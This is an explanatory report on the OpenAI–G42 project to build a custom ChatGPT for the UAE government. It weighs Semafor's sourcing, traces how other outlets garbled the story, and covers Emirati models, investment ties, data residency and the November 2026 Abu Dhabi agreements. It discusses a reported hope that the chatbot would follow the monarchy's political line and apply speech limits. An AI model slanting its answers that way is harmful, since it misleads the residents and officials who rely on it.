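# The OpenAI–G42 project to build a custom ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

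## What did Semafor report, and how firm is each claim?

On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The story, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), described a chatbot tuned to the local language, the country's political outlook and its restrictions on speech. Nearly everything publicly known about the project comes from this one story, written by Semafor's technology editor.

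His story covers both a fine-tuned chatbot for the UAE's government (the government version) and the ordinary public ChatGPT (global ChatGPT). Global ChatGPT stays available in the UAE, and OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law forbids certain content. Much of the later confusion about the project comes from treating the two products as one.

### The parties

In May 2025, OpenAI began OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments on data centres and customized versions of ChatGPT. The first partnership was in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank among the partners on a one-gigawatt computing cluster there.

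G42 describes itself as a technology holding group with business in government, healthcare, energy, finance and space. Its dealings with OpenAI date from October 2023, when the two companies agreed to bring OpenAI's models to sectors such as financial services, energy and healthcare, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi’s G42*. A month later the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, which is under American sanctions. Within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in the group, according to Fortune (2024). The business newsletter EnterpriseAM calls G42 state-owned, while Semafor's Gulf newsletter (2026) calls it "Abu Dhabi-backed".

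G42's tie to the state is plainer in its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is a brother of the UAE's president, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he attended the president's meeting with Altman in September 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025). The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi also names him as chairman of the emirate's artificial intelligence council. He therefore chairs the company that is helping to build the chatbot and holds high office in the government that is to use it. When a source tells a reporter what "the UAE" wants from the project, it is hard to know whether that wish came from a ministry, G42 or the ruling family.

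### What it means to tune a model

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Albergotti says that making a model comply with local law is a new kind of technical problem, partly because its answers vary in this way and partly because users find ways around its restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking.

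Engineers build such a model in stages, starting with pre-training, the most expensive, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including whatever Emirati Arabic the collection contains. Post-training covers all later training and shapes how the model answers, including when it refuses. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change a particular behaviour. For the UAE, the examples might be questions with good answers in the local dialect. A system message is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, such as "answer in Emirati Arabic", and requires no training. Users usually don't see these instructions, and whoever runs the chatbot can rewrite them quickly.

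Albergotti reported that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive, and instead "adds new layers" in post-training. A person familiar with the technique told him that subtle adjustments can make better use of the dialect samples already in the pre-training data. The word "layers" is ambiguous. A layer is a component of a neural network, and some fine-tuning methods add small components beside the existing ones, while others only adjust the model's existing parameters. Albergotti may also have used the word loosely to mean further rounds of training. On any of these readings, the result is a separate variant of the model, so OpenAI can change how the government version behaves without changing global ChatGPT.

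### The claims and their sources

Albergotti's sources are of unequal weight, and for some of his claims he gives no source.

| Claim | Who told Semafor | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and G42 are working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE | "People familiar with the matter" | Firm; the stage of the work is unclear |
| The version is for the government's use | OpenAI officials, unnamed | Firm; "use" is undefined |
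| It will accommodate local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | "People familiar with the matter" | Fairly firm as an aim |
| It "may" carry content restrictions | No source given | Open |
| The UAE hopes for a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One person who worked on the project | Plausible as a wish; no evidence that OpenAI agreed |
| Global ChatGPT stays, with changes where Emirati law requires them and notices to users | No source given; presented as OpenAI's plan | Firm as a plan |

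The statement about government use has the best source. Albergotti doesn't give the officials' names or titles, but they were speaking for OpenAI about its own product. By saying who the product is for, they implied that it exists, which also supports the first claim in the table. Albergotti credits that claim only to people familiar with the matter.

Semafor is less clear about how far the work had got. It describes OpenAI as "in talks" with G42 in the headline, as already working with G42 to build the custom ChatGPT in the first sentence, and as still settling details with G42 a few paragraphs later. These could all be true if engineers had started before the companies agreed on terms, and one of the sources had worked on the project, which fits that explanation. Semafor does not report a contract, price or delivery date.

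"Use by the country's government" could also mean two things. Civil servants might use the chatbot internally to draft documents and look up rules, or a ministry might put it on a public website to answer residents' questions. The officials' remark, as Albergotti relays it, fits both. The difference matters a good deal for the claim about politics, because a public chatbot would expose residents, not just officials, to any slant in its answers.

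Albergotti attributes the claims about language, outlook and speech to "people", without saying how many or from which company. He expects, with little hedging, that the finished product will be fluent in the dialect, which is the least surprising claim. He is more careful about restrictions, saying that the version "may" come with them. The story therefore supports the view that the parties wanted to take Emirati speech limits into account, but leaves open whether they had decided on any particular block.

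The most quoted claim, that the UAE hopes the chatbot will "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's", has the thinnest support. It comes from one person who worked on the project. That person could well know, but was describing a customer's hope, at second hand unless they were Emirati, and Albergotti does not say which side they worked for. He also does not report that OpenAI had accepted the request, or say whether a political line would mean refusing certain questions, leaving out criticism, or actively praising the rulers. The multiple sources he cites also mentioned the local "political outlook", which lends the claim some support, but less if they include the same person. It is reasonable to believe that someone on the Emirati side wanted this, but the story gives no evidence on whether anyone built it.

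The Semafor story cites no source for the plan for global ChatGPT, but an OpenAI document supports it. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day as the story, is a general statement on localization (adapting a shared model to one country's language, law and norms). In it, OpenAI promises to tell users when ChatGPT omits content for legal reasons. The statement names a pilot in Estonia and refers to other, unnamed countries, but does not mention the UAE or G42. Albergotti also describes the notices as part of global ChatGPT. He reports no such promise for the government version, so it may not include them.

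Three days later, Semafor summarized the story in its Gulf newsletter, again under Albergotti's name, in firmer terms. The summary cites OpenAI officials as the source for both the project and its intended user, and it says the chatbot "will be more attuned" to the political outlook and speech restrictions, dropping the article's "may". The officials may have said something further, but the changes more likely came from shortening the story, since the summary is a few sentences long and contains no new reporting. The longer article is the better guide to who said what.

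### How two products became one

Other outlets had only Semafor's story to work from, and most changed it slightly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* is an exception. In one short paragraph, it mentions both products, keeps the word "may", and attributes the claim about the political line to a single source.

Other outlets dropped some of Semafor's hedges. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes the government chatbot as one for the "UAE market", presents content restrictions as part of the design, and calls a hope that one person described "a key goal", though it does distinguish the chatbot from global ChatGPT. EnterpriseAM also made that distinction, but described the government version as "programmed to adhere to content guidelines", which is more than Semafor's sources had said.

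Two later accounts don't mention that global ChatGPT would remain available. People Matters' *OpenAI and G42 to build UAE-specific ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI officials "confirmed" the government use, as if they had done so independently of Semafor. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI and G42 to develop UAE-specific version of ChatGPT* (2026) also omits the political line, and describes the new system as "primarily" for government use, which leaves room for a public audience that the OpenAI officials had not mentioned. Someone who read only these two accounts could easily conclude that the UAE would get a single, custom ChatGPT in place of the usual one.

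Later accounts departed furthest from Semafor's report on the example about gay rights. To illustrate how notices in global ChatGPT might work, Albergotti wrote that if a country someday prohibited the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user there who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violated that country's law. He did not name the UAE in this sentence or attribute it to anyone. It comes directly after the passage on global ChatGPT, so it has no bearing on the government version.

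On the same day, the business site Sherwood News ran the headline "Report: OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE that prohibits LGBTQ+ content", which the news aggregator Ground News lists. Sherwood's *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE* says, citing Semafor, that the tailored version would follow the country's social laws and speech restrictions, "such as disallowing discussion of LGBTQ+ content". Albergotti's example in Semafor was about the public ChatGPT in an unnamed future country. The law he imagined concerned promotion, and his imagined user received an explanation. Sherwood applied the example to the UAE's custom version, changed promotion to discussion, and left out the explanation. It also omits that the intended user is the government, so the headline reads as news about what ordinary residents could ask. As of late October 2026, the headline had not changed.

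A personal blog post, Stas in Ops' *OpenAI and UAE Censorship* (2026), made the same transfer two days after Semafor's story and also attributed the claim about the monarchy's political line to OpenAI officials. The blog is minor, but if its attribution were correct, the weakest claim in the story would be an admission by the company, and Albergotti reported no such admission.

The Sherwood headline is not evidence of a planned ban, because its only source contains no report of one. The government version might still not discuss gay rights freely. Emirati law may well lead to limits on the subject, and "may come with content restrictions" is broad enough to cover it.

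### Confirmation, denial and correction

Semafor's story includes no comment from G42 or the UAE government, and Albergotti does not say whether he asked for any. No English-language statement from OpenAI, G42 or the government has surfaced since to confirm or deny the details or ask for a correction, though Arabic-language sources may have more. As of August 2026, the article had no correction note.

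OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that Semafor described the product correctly, since OpenAI officials had spoken to Semafor and the company had at least nine months to object to any errors. It is very little evidence either way about the political line, because neither OpenAI nor the Emirati government would have much reason to discuss that claim in public, whether or not it was true.

Reports of the agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 do not settle the question either. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) opens with a summary that covers government, investment, energy and a five-year arrangement to bring OpenAI's models to businesses and schools, but does not mention a ChatGPT tuned to Emirati dialect or politics. A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*,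 that the partnership "began early this year". That fits the date of Semafor's story but does not identify the government version as part of the partnership.

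## Why do the UAE and OpenAI want this?

The UAE already builds its own language models, several of them specifically for Arabic. Responding to Albergotti's story, Issandr Amrani, who writes the Arabist blog, found it odd that the country was not relying on these models, "even if they are not as advanced". Neither G42 nor the Emirati government has answered him publicly, so any explanation has to be inferred from what the models can do and who uses them.

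### The UAE's own models

Three organisations in Abu Dhabi do most of this work. G42 builds models for companies and government departments, now through its subsidiary Inception42. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) builds models at its Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory founded by the university's president, Eric Xing. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon models.

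By the end of 2023, G42 was already planning to bring both its own language model and OpenAI's into government, so the project that Semafor reported continued an existing policy. When G42's Inception unit released the Arabic model Jais that year, MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* named the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and Abu Dhabi's health department among the first organisations that would use the model and help improve it. G42 signed its partnership with OpenAI that October, and *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42* (Cabral, 2023) lists public services among the sectors the partnership would cover. Neither announcement describes a finished government chatbot.

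The programme has grown quickly since then. In December 2025, MBZUAI (2025) announced Jais 2, built with Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. MBZUAI (2026) followed in September 2026 with K2 Horizon, a set of six general-purpose models. Al-Ittihad's *Technology Innovation launches Falcon-Emirati and Arabic AI models* (2026) reports that the Technology Innovation Institute released a small model for the Emirati dialect in October. Jais 3 came out nine days later, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Jais 3, an AI system for speech, writing and agents in Arabic* (2026). The table gives sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. More parameters usually make a model more capable and more expensive to run.

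| Model | Released | Builder | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | Inception, Cerebras, MBZUAI | 70 billion | General use in Arabic |
| K2 Think V2 | Early 2026 | MBZUAI | 70 billion | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Siraj | July 2026 | Inception42, Microsoft | Not public | Arabic for government and business |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | MBZUAI | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | Reasoning, coding and multi-step tasks |
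| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | Technology Innovation Institute | 7 billion | Emirati vocabulary, idioms and culture |
| Jais 3 | October 2026 | MBZUAI, Inception42 | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | Arabic text and documents, with a separate speech model |

Not all of these models are entirely Emirati. MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Çelebi, 2025, *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5*). Days before Semafor's story, MBZUAI released a successor that it called "fully sovereign". Jais 3 is built on K2 Horizon, a local model.

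According to Al Bayan's *Inception42 launches the Arabic-language model Siraj* (2026), Inception42 and Microsoft built Siraj on an American model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They offer it through Compass, a platform run by Core42, another G42 company. Siraj therefore has much in common with the government version, since a G42 company adapted an OpenAI model to Arabic for government customers. But Al Bayan names Microsoft as the partner and does not mention ChatGPT, so Siraj could easily be a separate product. Either way, it partly answers Amrani, because G42's own Arabic models for government already include one that OpenAI trained.

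### What the local models lack

In February 2026, Albergotti explained the project by saying that only the United States and China could build models like those behind ChatGPT. The UAE has since come closer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor. That predecessor was presumably K2 Think V2, MBZUAI's newest reasoning model when Semafor's story appeared.

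Even the largest K2 Horizon model is probably well behind the best American ones. MBZUAI built it to compete with leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, with strong open models "of their size". The largest open-weight model in July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest K2 Horizon model, and Moonshot described its performance as approaching that of Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, 2026). Size is only a rough guide to quality, so this comparison suggests that K2 Horizon is behind the best American models but doesn't show by how much.

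A gap of this kind matters more for tasks with many steps than for a routine letter, which any of these models can probably draft. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it does so about 82 percent of the time. In June 2026 the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, described a plan to use agentic AI, software that carries out such tasks by itself, in designing public services, policies and procedures (TradeArabia, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, 2026). MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with agentic AI.

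The local models give the government more control. MBZUAI has published K2 Horizon's training data and code along with the finished models, so a ministry could train one to follow any political line without asking a foreign company. If the government had mainly wanted an obedient chatbot, this would have been the easier way to get one. Its interest in ChatGPT suggests it cared more about capability, or about the relationship with OpenAI and the United States, and wanted political alignment as well if it could get it. This argument is weaker for February 2026 because K2 Horizon did not exist yet, although K2 Think V2 and Jais 2 did.

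Better local models do not seem to have reduced the UAE's demand for OpenAI's. Two months after K2 Horizon came out, OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi that covered public-sector uses (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The UAE seems to want both. Fortune (2025) described its aim as a "seat at the table" rather than victory in the AI race, and a government that can fall back on its own models depends less on the goodwill of an American supplier. When Xing launched K2 Horizon, he similarly argued that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, not merely buy access to it.

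### What OpenAI gets

The UAE offers OpenAI customers, computing power and money. In the May 2025 announcement of Stargate UAE, its data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI said that the government, energy, healthcare, education and transport sectors would use its tools, and that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The government version would bring in a customer that might otherwise use another model. Albergotti points out that individual users in countries with strict censorship may turn to open-source chatbots, which they can run on their own machines without restrictions. The UAE government could also use open models, including those made at its own university.

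The computing power was supposed to come from Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. OpenAI planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. It estimated that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. In return, the UAE was to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States.

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, the month of Semafor's story. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its construction site, near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks* (2026) reported in September that the authorities were reconsidering the design of the wider campus,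 which is planned to reach five gigawatts. Four of its sources expected a network of sites across the country instead of one large campus, and officials were considering air defences, underground halls and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data.

The first phase has changed less. Two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that it would go ahead with some protection against air attack, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. State-backed companies kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects push ahead despite war risks* (2026). But the first 200 megawatts were apparently still not running in late autumn. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the end of the year as the target. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI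 Services* (2026), from late October, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026), a newswire release of 17 November, both described the opening as still to come.

A delay at Stargate UAE wouldn't necessarily delay the government version. A fine-tuned model can run in any suitable data centre, and Microsoft already has AI data centres in the UAE. The Stargate cluster matters more for large-scale use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished one-gigawatt cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models.

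### The money

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been visiting the UAE to raise money since 2023, according to Albergotti. Much of the Emirati money comes through MGX, an investment company set up in March 2024 by G42, a state AI council and the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX as one of the first four equity funders of Stargate in the United States, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

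MGX first invested in OpenAI itself in October 2024, when it joined a $6.6 billion funding round that valued the company at $157 billion. In October 2025 it bought more shares from existing shareholders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The money from this secondary sale went to those shareholders, so it did not pay for OpenAI's computers or research, but the purchase gave an Emirati state-linked fund a larger stake in the company's success. In September 2025, MBZUAI gave Altman its first honorary doctorate.

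When Semafor's story appeared, Altman was seeking another $50 billion, and Albergotti thought Abu Dhabi might be crucial to raising it. By mid-April OpenAI had announced a $110 billion round, which valued the company at $840 billion including the new money, according to S&P Global (2026). It is unclear how much of that round came from the Gulf, so it doesn't show that OpenAI depended on Emirati investors when the project began.

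The evidence is better for the next round. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the American investment company BlackRock about raising $30 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, but lowered that to $1.25 trillion and cut the amount it sought by at least a third. TMTPost's *UAE investor group set to be largest investor in OpenAI's new funding round* put the Emirati commitment at billions of dollars, while the Japanese company SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. At the end of October, OpenAI had secured $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) gave the same sum a week later. By then, the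 round's success depended a good deal on Emirati investors.

### The American government's terms

The UAE cannot build Stargate UAE without American permission, because exporters need a licence from the US government to send the most advanced AI chips there. The Biden administration used these licences as a bargaining tool. According to CSIS, it reasoned that countries would accept conditions on security and on their ties with China because China could not offer an equally good package of chips, models and cloud services. In late 2024 the administration reportedly licensed exports of Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE.

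In November 2023, G42 sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave a commercial reason as well as a political one. Fortune (2023) reported him saying of Chinese AI companies that "they're not leaders in this domain".

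The break with China may be less complete than it sounds. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees. The state telecoms company e& has kept working with Huawei, and at the last published count e& owned 40 percent of the company that builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. CSIS raises both points as reasons for scepticism. Its researchers advised the United States to proceed with caution, even after meeting senior officials and touring a data centre on a trip that the UAE embassy helped to arrange.

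The Trump administration went further than its predecessor. During the president's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a technology partnership and the five-gigawatt campus, which a consortium led by G42 would build, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Reuters summarises the bargain as American chips and technology in return for the UAE cutting AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's American data centres.

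These terms give the UAE another reason to want an American chatbot. The strongest models it could download and adapt freely are probably Chinese, and basing government services on one would be hard to reconcile with a promise to cut AI ties with China. The promise may not cover models that anyone can download, though, and nobody involved has said this concern influenced the choice of ChatGPT.

The published terms have little to do with speech. CSIS suggests that export conditions could also secure promises about responsible use of AI, but the commitments it reports from G42 concern Chinese suppliers and data-centre security. This gap is notable because of what American officials knew about the customer. The same study cites reporting that the Emirati state and DarkMatter, a company it controlled, had spied on journalists and activists for years, and that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter after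 it was dissolved.

### Does investment buy influence over the product?

The UAE may have paid for a chatbot that agrees with its rulers. The best argument for this is that the investor and the customer are closely linked. Sheikh Tahnoon heads MGX and also holds posts at G42 and in the government. He could make his wishes known without a contract clause, and a company that expects to ask him for money again has a reason to listen. The timing also fits. Semafor's story appeared four months after MGX bought shares in the secondary sale, while Altman was raising more money. In November 2026, OpenAI signed its Abu Dhabi agreements while funds from the region were discussing the next round.

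But OpenAI had agreed to work with G42 on public services a year before MGX first invested, so MGX's investments in 2024 and 2025 cannot explain why the partnership began. The hope of investment may have played a part from the start, since Altman was already looking for money in the UAE in 2023. OpenAI also adapts ChatGPT for countries that are not known to have invested in it, such as Estonia, where it has a pilot, so a country does not have to be a large investor to get a localized version. Investment could still affect how far OpenAI is willing to go in meeting the political part of the UAE's request, which Estonia is unlikely to have made.

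The shares would bring little formal power, since even $10 billion would buy less than one percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If investors have any influence over the product, it more likely comes from OpenAI's need to raise more money than from their voting rights. Abu Dhabi also had a financial reason to invest. OpenAI's valuation rose about eightfold in the two years after MGX first invested, though part of that increase was new money.

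The UAE also depends on the United States and OpenAI. It needs American chips, and OpenAI can refuse a political request knowing that the government's alternatives are weaker models or a strained relationship with Washington. No public report connects an investment to any feature of the government version or describes an Emirati investor asking for one. The size of MGX's stake and the price of the project are not public either. The money makes it plausible that OpenAI would listen to a request for a favourable political line, but it is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to one.

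## What had been delivered by December 2026, and who can see the data?

OpenAI had publicly delivered two things in the UAE by December 2026. One was the standard ChatGPT with a guarantee that most of a customer's data stays in the country. The other was a pilot that helps Abu Dhabi officials check food imports against the rules. Neither resembles the chatbot Semafor described.

### ChatGPT inside the country

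On 27 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), the company began offering data residency in the UAE for new workspaces on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. Data residency guarantees that OpenAI stores a customer's data inside the country. The offer also covered some customers who build OpenAI's models into their own software, and OpenAI widened it a month later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* notes that the guarantee applied only to stored data. When an employee in Abu Dhabi asked a question, the model could still run on processors in another country.

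Inference residency closes most of that gap by guaranteeing that the model also runs inside the country. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed the UAE by early June 2026, but the company did not announce the service until August. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* noted that only the United States and Europe already had it.

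At first the service supported only GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.6 family was already out, as tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* also listed image generation, the newer form of memory and ChatGPT Work (a mode for longer tasks) as missing. By late October customers could use GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model, according to OpenAI, and a month later they had the whole GPT-5.6 family. By then OpenAI had removed image generation and ChatGPT Work from its list of missing features, but the list included workspace agents.

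Customers elsewhere were meanwhile getting newer models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 began to reach Enterprise customers on 7 October, and that GPT-6.1 Terra, which followed on 26 October, does not support UAE inference residency. An Emirati organisation that insists on local processing therefore gets models about a generation old. That is an awkward drawback for a government whose best reason to choose ChatGPT over Emirati models was probably capability.

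It is also unclear how many government departments use the service. When data residency arrived, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users* (Dayanand) listed ten Emirati organisations working with OpenAI's models, including G42, Mubadala and several universities, but no ministry. Abu Dhabi's civil servants have another chatbot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the Department of Government Enablement (2026) made the emirate's standard AI tool and has licensed for 35,000 of them.

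### What happens to a prompt

A civil servant whose department has ChatGPT Enterprise with both guarantees might upload a PDF and ask for a summary. OpenAI would first check her login, choose servers for the request and extract the text from the file. These steps run on ordinary processors, and OpenAI does not promise to keep them in the UAE. Login checks and routing reveal little about the document, but text extraction involves its whole contents, so a confidential file could leave the country before the model processes it. OpenAI says it automatically deletes data held temporarily abroad once the data is no longer needed.

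The model then generates the summary from the question and the extracted text. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the heavy computation, which must be in the UAE under inference residency. OpenAI also stores the question, the file, the answer and any backups in the UAE.

If the civil servant asks about something recent, ChatGPT may search the web or use a connected app. Any data it sends to another company falls under that company's storage and privacy terms. Her department can switch off web search, but answers would then rely on the model's training.

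Some records about her may also be stored abroad, including login data, billing details and usage statistics. They could show that she used ChatGPT late on a particular evening, but not what she asked. If the department adds inference residency later, the guarantee will cover only new conversations, not old ones she continues.

Not all processing stays in the region, according to OpenAI's help page. Middle East AI News described model execution as staying "entirely within national borders", which is accurate for the model's own computation, but readers could easily take it to mean that nothing leaves the country. OpenAI is working on broader guarantees for customers who need them, but in late November it was still developing the plan.

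### The November agreements

On 2 November 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, and OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in the emirate. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the account by the state news agency, WAM.

The agreement with the Abu Dhabi government launched Machine-Readable Government, a project to turn selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can check cases against. The Department of Government Enablement runs the project, and the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is using the first pilot for food imports.

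In a hypothetical example, a regulation requires every shipment of frozen chicken to have a health certificate no more than 30 days old. The machine-readable version is a short set of conditions (the product is frozen chicken, a certificate is present, its date falls within the limit), each linked to the clause it comes from. The system finds the product and the date in the importer's papers, tests the conditions and returns a result with a link to the clause. An official then decides whether to let the shipment in. The announcements don't give error rates or specify how much of the checking is done by a language model and how much by ordinary software, which would apply a date limit more reliably.

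Officials can easily check whether a linked clause supports the result. The links help much less if the system has overlooked a rule that should have applied, because there is no link to the missing rule. Officials would have to know the regulations well enough to notice the gap, and they may have little time to look. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) reports that approvals that took days of manual review could take minutes.

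According to CairoScene, the project is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. But the planned uses include freelance licences and checks on compliance with staff rules, which can both affect someone's livelihood. These uses would stay within the limit as long as an official signs off each case, so the protection depends on how carefully officials review the system's output.

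Even without the case checks, officials could use a common format for regulations to find rules that overlap or contradict each other across departments, or to test a proposed change before adopting it. Abu Dhabi also plans to connect the project to TAMM, its platform for more than 1,200 public and private services.

Accounts of the project's current size differ. CairoScene mentions uses "currently active across 40 government entities", while Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) says that only "a single pilot" exists today. The larger figure probably counts Abu Dhabi's other AI tools. In February, months before this project launched, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) said that more than 100 AI uses were already running across the emirate's government.

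The other three agreements have less to do with public administration:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reports that the first use is planning oil and gas fields, where ADNOC hopes to get in hours a plan that now takes months. The companies have not disclosed the price or a start date.
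- Mubadala will use OpenAI's models with Inception42 to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the UAE. OpenAI supplies models and engineers, and Inception42 adds consultants and its own experience of applying AI.

### Is any of this the government version?

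The food-import pilot is the closest match because it has the same partners as the custom ChatGPT project and a government user. But the pilot checks documents against regulations, whereas Albergotti described a chatbot fluent in Emirati dialect.

| | Government version, as Semafor described it | ChatGPT with UAE residency | Food-import pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The UAE's government | Companies, public bodies and universities | Officials at one Abu Dhabi authority |
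| What it does | Works as a chatbot | Works as a chatbot | Checks import cases against rules |
| Emirati dialect | Expected | No special tuning announced | No special tuning announced |
| Political outlook and speech limits | Reported as aims | No special tuning announced | No special tuning announced |
| G42's part | Builds it with OpenAI | Customer | Works on it through Inception42 |

The five-year agreement could more easily include the government version. It covers government, runs long enough for a large project, and joins OpenAI to a G42 company. But the official text refers only to "frontier models", and that wording would also fit a partnership to spread OpenAI's standard models.

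The November agreement on public administration is also with a different government from the one Semafor named. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and the Department of Government Enablement belongs to Abu Dhabi alone. Albergotti wrote that the chatbot was for "the country's government", which most naturally means the federal government. The federal government has its own AI programme, and in May 2026 it introduced four AI agents, for procurement, tax auditing, technical support and what it calls customer happiness, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*. Albergotti or his sources may have used the phrase loosely, since G42 and the most powerful people in the federal government are all in Abu Dhabi.

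The early-2026 start date that a senior Abu Dhabi official gave Essaid does not show that the two projects are linked, because Abu Dhabi was starting several AI projects then. Four days after Semafor's story, the Department of Government Enablement and G42's Inception announced tools for procurement and staffing without mentioning OpenAI.

None of the announcements from August or November 2026 describes a ChatGPT adapted to Emirati dialect, politics or speech limits. Such a model was probably not part of the November package, because Abu Dhabi would have had good reason to advertise at least the dialect, which is a matter of national pride and unlikely to offend anyone abroad. OpenAI could still be developing the government version, could have dropped it, or could be running a version in a few offices without publicity. The lack of publicity would suit both sides if the model does follow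 a political line, and the public help page would not necessarily list a model made for one customer.

### Who can read the chats?

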